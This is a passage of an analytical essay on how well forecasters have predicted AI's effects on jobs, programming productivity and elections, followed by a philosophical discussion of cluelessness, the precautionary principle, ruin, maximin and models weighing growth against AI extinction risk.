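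The magazine is a little generous in considering Hinton right about the technology. Its evidence is that US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but a product that flags urgent scans or sharpens blurred ones does not have to read scans better than a radiologist. Hinton's larger mistake was to treat reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also compare their findings with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to other doctors and take responsibility for the report.

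Suppose reading scans takes up 40% of a radiologist's time and software halves that time. Each patient then takes 80% as much time as before, so a radiologist can handle 25% more patients. Hospitals will need fewer radiologists only if the number of patients grows by less than 25%. A forecaster would have to estimate both the time saved and the growth in demand, and Hinton mentioned neither. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage would now be worse, and it would take many years to train the missing doctors.

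Other forecasters have been wrong about the technology itself. Herbert Simon, who had shown in the 1950s that a public forecast could allow for people's reactions to it, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they still could not, so employers never had such machines to respond to.

### The warning about white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people might do the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. A month later he said that the technology might inherently cause lasting job losses.

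Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, compared these statements with an analysis that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published in July 2026. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had risen no faster among people whose jobs include many tasks that users automate with Claude, the company's AI model, than among people in less exposed jobs.

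It is too early to call Amodei wrong. The early end of his range has passed without anything like 10% unemployment, but the range runs until May 2030. He also said "could" and gave no probability, so even low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly contradict him. McCrory made a more testable forecast, that unemployment would not be noticeably higher a year later. But he added "at least not because of AI", which will be hard to check.

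McCrory attributes the lack of an effect partly to AI's limited capability. AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder, and Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database. Complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its mistakes. If he is right, capability at whole jobs has grown more slowly than benchmark scores, so a forecaster could predict the scores perfectly and still overestimate how much work an employer could hand over to AI.

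The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also found little evidence of an effect. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear shift in the mix of occupations since AI arrived.

Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and agreed that AI had not displaced workers across the economy. But by June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed occupations. This gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from employers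 hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The laboratory at Stanford where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work also organised a public statement in July 2026. Over 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time of ABC News' report, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. This is compatible with the laboratory's own finding, which covers the past few years. Because the statement gives no probabilities, nobody will be able to score it as a forecast.

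### Why the labour studies disagree

McCrory studied the same labour market as Brynjolfsson and colleagues, over much the same period, and both could be right about what they measured. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may stay at university or take a job in a café, and neither choice adds to unemployment. The statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked belongs to no occupation. Comparing unemployment between occupations can therefore miss people who were never hired into those occupations. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's researchers did find tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

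The 19% gap compares employment of young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations, and is not the share of those in exposed occupations who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, the first group ended up 19% behind the second. If two occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have entered the first enter the second instead, employment becomes 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18%, although as many young people have jobs as before. The real gap may have other causes, but the number of people out of work cannot be determined from its size alone.

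Some studies also average over groups that AI affects differently. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, even after including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching. *Graduating into Disruption* (US Census Bureau, 2026), published the same month, found that among new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

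Both results can be true. If a fifth of graduates come from the most exposed subjects, a five-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only one point. If a survey of 1,000 recent graduates finds 8% unemployed, sampling error alone could move that figure by about 1.7 points either way, so a one-point rise would be very hard to detect. Both studies also count a graduate who accepts a worse-paid job as employed, so that loss appears only in the earnings figures.

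Nearly all of this research depends on ranking occupations by their exposure to AI, and the think tank Brookings describes the results so far as inconclusive. *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such rankings. Furman worked at two White House offices that employed similar junior economists. At one, the economists mostly analysed data and wrote memos, and he thinks AI could do 95% of what he did there as a young man. At the other, they mostly ran meetings and built coalitions, which AI cannot do. A ranking that gives all economists the same score would obscure any difference between the two groups.

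Economists have not agreed on what caused the gap among young workers either. According to Fortune (2026), critics blamed interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms and distortions from remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and controlled for interest rates and remote work. It has also kept growing since interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. These findings make it less likely that the gap is a quirk of one company's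 payroll data, but they do not identify its cause.

Evidence from individual firms cannot establish how AI affects total demand for labour. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the firms most exposed to AI were replacing a dollar of labour spending with about three cents of AI spending. It notes that total demand for labour could still grow, for instance if firms need more people to install and maintain AI systems.

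### Faster programmers and finished software

Programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own work, even though this should be one of the easier effects to forecast, because they adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

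With so few developers, the slowdown was uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. In an article on how it communicates its results, METR (2025) called the finding that people are bad at estimating the speed-up much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. In both errors, the developers misjudged the effect of using AI on code they already knew well, not what AI systems could do on a test.

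When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

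The developers had come to depend on the tools, so fewer of them were willing to work without them, which a trial needs for comparison. People can adapt so much to a technology that its effect becomes harder to measure. In May, METR (2026) ran a survey instead, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

Two larger studies tracked programmers' output without a randomised trial. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within twelve months. The measure was pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, those active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached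 its target in the tenth month.

Since the company had made pull requests a target, Goodhart's law suggests that engineers might split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output changed only slightly when the target was announced and rose mainly after each developer began using AI, by about 12% at first and then further as the developer used AI more. Their main estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised output by 46%, well short of the doubling. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain figures. Conditions at the company were also close to ideal, with unlimited access to the tools, so gains at other firms would probably be smaller.

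With the extra code, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though this measure would miss code that is merely hard to maintain. Gains were about 12% in projects begun before 2022, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 44% in newer ones. This fits the METR trial, where experienced developers worked on mature projects.

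AI can increase how much code developers write without increasing how much software people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside a developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than those who did not. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total downloads did not rise.

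Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages of production that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, where 0 would mean that one cannot make up for a lack of the other at all. To see what such a low figure implies, let C be the amount of code written and H the human work of choosing, reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, the amount of finished software is

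Y = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When C rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code could not raise Y by more than 26%. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, and real projects will differ, but the example shows how a huge gain at one stage can produce only a modest gain at the end.

The ceiling applies only while people do the rest of the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, software had already taken over much of the reviewing. Quartz (2026) adds that the GitHub study left out companies' internal software, and that part of the gap may be a delay, since code written today may not reach users for months. Anyone forecasting the effect of better coding tools therefore has to say which stages people will still control, and for how long.

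### Deepfakes and elections

Forecasters also assumed that cheaper production would have a large effect on the 2024 elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many commentators expected large numbers of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI makes to look or sound real. Less than two weeks after the survey was published, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

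The predicted flood of AI election fakes did not appear, at least where researchers could count them. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that during major elections, AI content about politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and judged that for the rest, someone could have made similarly misleading content cheaply without AI.

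Forecasters were right that the tools could produce convincing fakes, but wrong to assume that a shortage of fakes had been limiting misinformation. Campaigners could already use old photographs with false captions or videos edited out of context, and voters had limited attention for any of it. Downloads from the app stores were similarly limited, and did not rise when more apps became available.

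These counts may miss fakes in private messages, which are harder for researchers to find than those on public platforms, and they do not measure how fakes affected votes. They also leave out cases where politicians dismiss real evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. The warnings may also have prevented some of the fakes they predicted, though nobody knows how many. In February 2024 US regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, and twenty technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content.

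Later elections could turn out differently, because tools for making video have improved much since 2024. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. The same video might have changed the result of a race decided by a few thousand votes, so her victory is weak evidence about the risk in a close election.

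### What the pattern supports

People who correctly foresaw what AI would be able to do often failed to foresee its social effects, but their mistakes were rather ordinary. Hinton could have asked radiologists how they spent their working time. Anyone predicting a flood of election fakes could have looked at how easily people were already misleading voters without AI. These errors are better evidence of careless reasoning from tasks to outcomes than of a complex system that nobody could have understood. The labour studies are stronger evidence that social effects are hard to predict, since careful economists with good data still cannot agree on how AI has already affected young workers, let alone how it will affect them.

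The cases also don't establish that forecasts about AI's social effects are usually too dramatic. That impression comes partly from which forecasts people remember. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the tracker AI Forecast Ledger, collects the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026 it had resolved five. One had come true, and the other four had predicted too much too soon. Todd, who looked mainly at numerical forecasts from panels and surveys, found the opposite error. Neither collection is a random sample of forecasts, so they can't establish a general error rate, either separately or combined.

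The cases also overlap, because most of the labour studies describe one country over the same few years. When several of them find no rise in unemployment, they partly repeat the same observation. Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast runs until 2033 and Amodei's five-year forecast until 2030, so the verdict on either could still change, as it did for the 1973 forecast about bank tellers.

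## Whether unpredictability is a reason to weigh possible harms

Governments and developers cannot wait until 2033 to decide which AI systems to release and which to restrict. If they accept that nobody can predict what a new system will do to society, they might ignore the unknown effects, on the grounds that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. They might instead presume that the effects will be good, because past technologies mostly helped. Or they might weigh possible harms separately from the average effect.

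Each of these conclusions requires assumptions beyond unpredictability. The argument that possible harms and benefits cancel out requires that people have no more reason to expect harm than benefit, and that only the average outcome matters. The argument from past technologies requires that new technologies resemble old ones, and that history is a fair sample of what could have happened. People who would weigh harms separately assume that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, or that some losses are permanent.

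### When unknown effects cancel

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are clueless about nearly all the consequences of their actions. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), the argument starts from acts that affect which people will exist. Such acts have vast effects that no one can work out, and the foreseeable consequences are tiny by comparison.

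In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains that the act can be trivial. If someone helps an old lady across a road, both of them continue home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, even this short delay will very probably mean a different child. Everything that child goes on to do then depends on the decision to help.

Large numbers of good and bad effects usually don't come close to cancelling out. If n independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total averages zero, but its typical size grows in proportion to √n. With 100 effects, the total is typically about 8 away from zero, and with 10,000 it is about 80 away.

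Nobody knows in advance whether an action's unforeseeable effects will be good or bad overall. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Someone who gives the two stories equal probability can leave both out of the decision because their expected effects cancel, even though the actual effects do not.

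Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Applied without limits, the rule contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance of red is one-half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one-tenth when they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unlimited rule. People sensibly give heads a 50% chance when they know nothing about a coin, and the two stories about the dictator are as symmetrical as the coin's two sides. *Clues for consequentialists* replies to Lenman with the statistical argument that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if most effects of a single act are unknown.

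Greaves calls these cases simple. In complex cases, people have particular reasons to expect one option to have better indirect effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Good evidence shows how many children's lives the nets save. But saving children also changes population size, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Outside funding might also lead governments to neglect their own health services. The arguments on each side are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving the two sides equal probability. Greaves also counts large government decisions as complex cases, such as going to war or raising taxes to pay for schools.

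Machine learning is a complex case, like the bednets. Shared screening software may shut the same applicants out of many jobs, while faster analysis of scans may shorten the wait for a diagnosis. Neither possibility has an exact opposite that would cancel it out. The cancelling argument therefore works for accidents of timing, such as which strangers a delivery robot delays, but not for effects that people have specific reasons to expect. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, effects might not cancel even in the simple cases, which would further weaken the cancelling argument.

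Complex cluelessness is not an argument for caution either. Greaves represents it as holding several sets of probabilities. Suppose a government is deciding whether to release a system, and release does 10 units of good on average on one credible estimate but 5 units of harm on another. A permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so it allows both release and refusal. A strict rule forbids any option if some alternative is better on at least one estimate, so it forbids both. Greaves thinks a third account is the most promising, on which it is indeterminate which choice is permissible. None of the three gives the government a reason to prefer refusal.

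### What past technologies show

People who presume that a new technology will do good can point to vaccines, electric light, refrigeration and the telephone. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the technology can reasonably start with how earlier ones turned out, much as Farmer and Lafond used the past costs of many technologies to forecast the costs of each one. This is a good reason not to treat every new product as a threat.

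Past technologies turned out well on average after people had corrected and restricted them. Cars, for example, now have seat belts and run on unleaded petrol, and drivers must pass a test. The good average result therefore cannot support releasing a technology without such measures, or show that the measures were unnecessary.

A good average is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a historian lists 100 major technologies and finds that none caused a global catastrophe. Even if each had carried a 3% risk, the chance of finding no catastrophes would have been about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record makes risks much above 3% unlikely, but it is easily consistent with a 1% risk.

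The record is even weaker evidence about disasters that would leave no survivors. If each of 100 technologies had a 1% chance of killing everyone on a planet, historians would survive on about 366 of 1,000 such planets. They would survive on all of another 1,000 planets where every technology was safe. Historians on both kinds of planet would find that no technology had ever caused extinction, so they couldn't tell from this record which kind they lived on. Philosophers disagree about whether a historian should still think his planet is more likely to be safe because more historians live on safe planets. Even if he should, the odds that his planet is safe are less than three to one.

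In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) describe the Russian roulette fallacy, which is to conclude that an action is safe because it has not yet led to disaster. A revolver is not safe because it did not fire last time. They accept that a very long record can be reassuring, and they trust nature because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But if a failure would have left nobody to count it, even a record that long would show only survival. Fossils are better evidence because they show how often life has suffered mass extinctions and survived.

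The survivor problem does not affect smaller harms. Lead poisoning, industrial accidents and bank failures leave plenty of witnesses, so people can learn from history how often technologies cause them.

### When spread alone matters

Even if the unknown effects of a technology are zero on average, their total may be very large in either direction. Ignoring them is reasonable only if a large gain makes up for an equally large loss. It often doesn't, because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

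Economists often represent this by treating welfare as the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare. Suppose a society has an equal chance of gaining or losing 50% of its wealth. The average change in wealth is zero, but the average change in welfare is

½ ln(1.5) + ½ ln(0.5) = ½ ln(0.75) ≈ −0.144.

The gamble is as bad as a guaranteed fall to e^(−0.144), or about 87%, of present wealth. This equivalent loss of about 13% comes entirely from the spread of possible outcomes.

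The cost shrinks quickly as the stakes fall. An equal chance of gaining or losing 10% is only as bad as a certain loss of 0.5%. Independent risks also offset each other. If the society divides its wealth equally among 100 unrelated ventures, each equally likely to gain or lose 50%, the cost drops from 13% to about 0.1%. The cost drops much less if the ventures tend to fail together, as firms that rely on the same algorithm might.

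Spread in the possible outcomes counts against an action, but a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it. With logarithmic welfare, an equal chance of doubling or halving wealth is neutral, and any better gamble is worth accepting. This result comes from averaging welfare instead of money and needs no special principle of caution. Spread can be an advantage if people can keep the good results and abandon the bad ones in time, which gives option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

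### Ruin

A society that loses half its wealth can rebuild, but one that dies out cannot. Taleb and colleagues borrow the term "ruin" from the study of gambling and insurance, where it means a loss so complete that the player cannot return to the game. If each of n independent actions has a probability p of causing ruin, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% after 1,000 actions, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 46,000. An official who approved each action because its own risk was tiny would eventually approve one that caused ruin. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

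That conclusion holds only if the risk stays above some minimum each time. If the first action carries a 1% risk and each later action half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many actions follow. A society that becomes safer fast enough can therefore survive a long series of small risks.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Treating ruin as infinitely harmful makes it impossible to compare dangerous options. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin has the same expected harm as a one-in-two chance, although anyone would prefer the smaller risk. If refusing a technology also carried some chance of ruin, for example because the technology could have stopped a pandemic, using it and refusing it would both be infinitely bad.

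A more useful idea from Taleb and colleagues is to ask whether harm could spread through the whole system. An analyst can often answer this by studying how the parts connect, without predicting the particular harm. Taleb and colleagues don't apply the precautionary principle to vaccination, or to small amounts of nuclear energy, where an accident would do local damage. They apply it to genetically modified crops because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants, and nobody could then recall them. But something can spread worldwide without being able to cause ruin, so they would also need to show how the crops could cause it.

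The argument from ruin applies to AI only if a system could credibly cause extinction or an equally permanent collapse. Most machine-learning products do not meet this standard. A biased hiring tool could harm millions of people, but society would survive and could replace it. For such cases, Taleb and colleagues accept that precaution is one consideration among others.

Where ruin is possible, doubts about the forecast increase the risk. Suppose the effect of an action follows a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that any result below −4 means ruin. The probability of ruin is about 0.003%. If the forecaster knows less than she thought and the standard deviation is really 2, the probability is about 2.3%, roughly 700 times as high. Very good results also become more likely, but they cannot undo ruin. Taleb and colleagues therefore say that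 people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, not less.

### Choosing by the worst case

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, one proposal is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, which is hard to defend in general.

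The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable under four conditions, which he drew from John Rawls:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that far-fetched threats do not count.

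Buying insurance fits these conditions well. The money someone spends to insure a house matters little compared with losing the house. Gardiner thinks climate change fits the conditions too, and that much of the dispute about it is over whether they hold.

For advanced AI, the conditions on probability and on unacceptable outcomes are the easiest to satisfy, at least for people who think that AI could cause extinction. Judging whether that outcome is realistic requires evidence. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could add above a safe minimum. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, nevertheless describes AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, because it combines uncertain costs and benefits with a meaningful risk of catastrophe. Cass Sunstein thinks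 AI cannot overcome the limits on social prediction, and in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) he mentions AI as a case where people may be able to describe the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

Cautious rules can also contradict one another. The encyclopedia describes a dying lake that could be treated with iron acetate. One group of scientists thinks the treatment would save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die either way. The lake's death counts as −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favours doing nothing. But leaving a curable lake untreated is 7 worse than treating it, while treating a lake needlessly is only 5 worse than leaving it alone. Minimising the greatest possible regret therefore means treating the lake. *There is no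 core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single rule or formula can capture precaution.

Greg Bognar objected that Gardiner's rule is redundant because, where its conditions hold, people would make the same choice by giving all outcomes equal probability and maximising expected welfare. Defenders of precaution reply that assigning equal probabilities creates an illusion of control, because it treats real life as if the odds were known.

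*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a middle position, which gives worst cases extra attention without making them the only concern. It bases this on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. In a simple version, a person scores each option by a weighted combination of its average and its worst outcome. In the example with 7 or 6 against 15 or 5, the worst outcome would need more than 78% of the weight for the safer option to win. Most people are probably not that cautious about ordinary stakes, though they might be about extinction.

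### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023; final version 2024) calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the paper's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The society chooses how long to use AI, and if it survives, people keep the higher consumption forever.

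Using AI for longer makes sense as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. The best time to stop is when

v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate. Americans' willingness to pay for safety puts v at about 6 today. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so the society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10.

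How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption and v rises by 1 each time ln(c) does. Consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, which takes about four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. The earlier gamble on 50% of wealth is as bad as a certain loss of 25% when γ is 2, compared with 13% when γ is 1.

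Doubling δ from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ to 5, which is below 6. Even with logarithmic welfare, the society should then not use AI at all, whereas at 1% it should use it for 40 years. Jones describes both values of δ as completely made up, and nobody knows the true risk to within a factor of two.

His second model treats extinction as a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and also allows AI to lengthen lives. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In the columns for longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

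| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much welfare consumption can bring. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk. A lower death rate and a risk of extinction both affect whether people live or die, so the benefit of a lower death rate does not shrink as people get richer.

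Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because more is at stake. This result resembles Taleb's view. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

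Many people will find that last figure absurd. It depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this, and that doing so could lower the acceptable risks. His models also omit spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers there, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

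### Refusal has risks too

In law and politics, giving possible harms separate weight is usually called the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further by calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

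Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle is useless because it forbids everything. Approving a new drug exposes patients to side effects and delaying it leaves them with the disease, so if the possibility of harm is enough to forbid a choice, a government can do neither. The same applies to AI, where either releasing or withholding a diagnostic system might lead doctors to miss tumours.

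Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, so patients whom a new drug injures attract more attention than patients who die waiting for it. They assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. They also overlook the wider effects of regulation itself, which Sunstein calls system neglect.

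Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks an unusually extreme version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most versions apply only to severe harms and require some evidence that the threat is plausible. The risks of acting and of refusing are also rarely equal. Leaded petrol offered cheap protection against engine knock but threatened to poison much of the population, so caution would not have left an official in 1925 unable to decide. Sunstein answers that mild versions like the Rio Declaration's are trivial because everybody already accepts them, but the long delay in banning leaded petrol suggests that not everybody does.

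This reply works when only one option carries a severe risk. It helps much less with a technology that might cause a catastrophe and might also save millions of lives. Taleb and colleagues face this problem when supporters of modified crops point to hunger. They compare the argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that better farm policy and vitamin supplements would be safer remedies. The comparison is fair if such remedies exist and governments will use them. Otherwise, people who refuse the crops are accepting some deaths to avoid a risk of more, and should say so. Supporters of an AI ban would similarly have to explain how they would find the cures that AI might have found.

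### Regulation can backfire as well

Another objection is that the argument from complexity also counts against caution. If society is a complex adaptive system, a law intervenes in it just as a new technology does. Legislators cannot foresee how companies and users will respond, so they are no more justified in presuming that a restriction is safe than developers are in presuming that a product is safe.

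*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes how companies might respond to rules that sort AI systems by risk. A company might split a high-risk product into parts that each count as low-risk, or move the work to a country with weaker rules. It might also become very good at documentation while the harm continued somewhere less visible. These are plausible cases of Goodhart's law, but Paz does not measure how often they occur. Paz still wants governments to regulate AI, but to simulate rules in advance, monitor the results and revise the rules as they learn.

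The economist Albert Hirschman studied objections of this kind in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for all and of the welfare state had used the same three arguments for two centuries:

- Perversity: the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. A strict licensing law might, for instance, drive dangerous AI research into secret laboratories.
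- Futility: the reform will change nothing. Developers might keep every model just below the size at which a rule applies.
- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable that people already have. A law against AI fakes might let officials suppress honest reporting.

Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he noticed that the claim that a reform will backfire (perversity) fits badly with the claim that it will change nothing (futility). Futility implies that society is so stable that laws hardly affect it, while perversity requires society to react strongly. A critic who makes both claims about the same law needs to explain how both could be true. Saying that a restriction *will* backfire is also a confident forecast about a complex system. Someone who thinks such forecasts are impossible can say only that it might backfire, which leaves open how likely that is and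 how much damage it would do.

Defenders of caution reply that wrongly permitting a technology can be worse than wrongly restricting one, because some harm is irreversible. A government that restricts a harmless technology can repeal the law and lose only some years of benefit, but nobody can correct the mistake of permitting one that causes extinction. Taleb and colleagues add that removing a source of danger is usually safer than adding something new to control it, and they warn that a specific action against a perceived threat is almost certain to have unforeseen consequences. Their argument therefore supports not deploying a risky AI system much more than it supports deploying a second one to control it.

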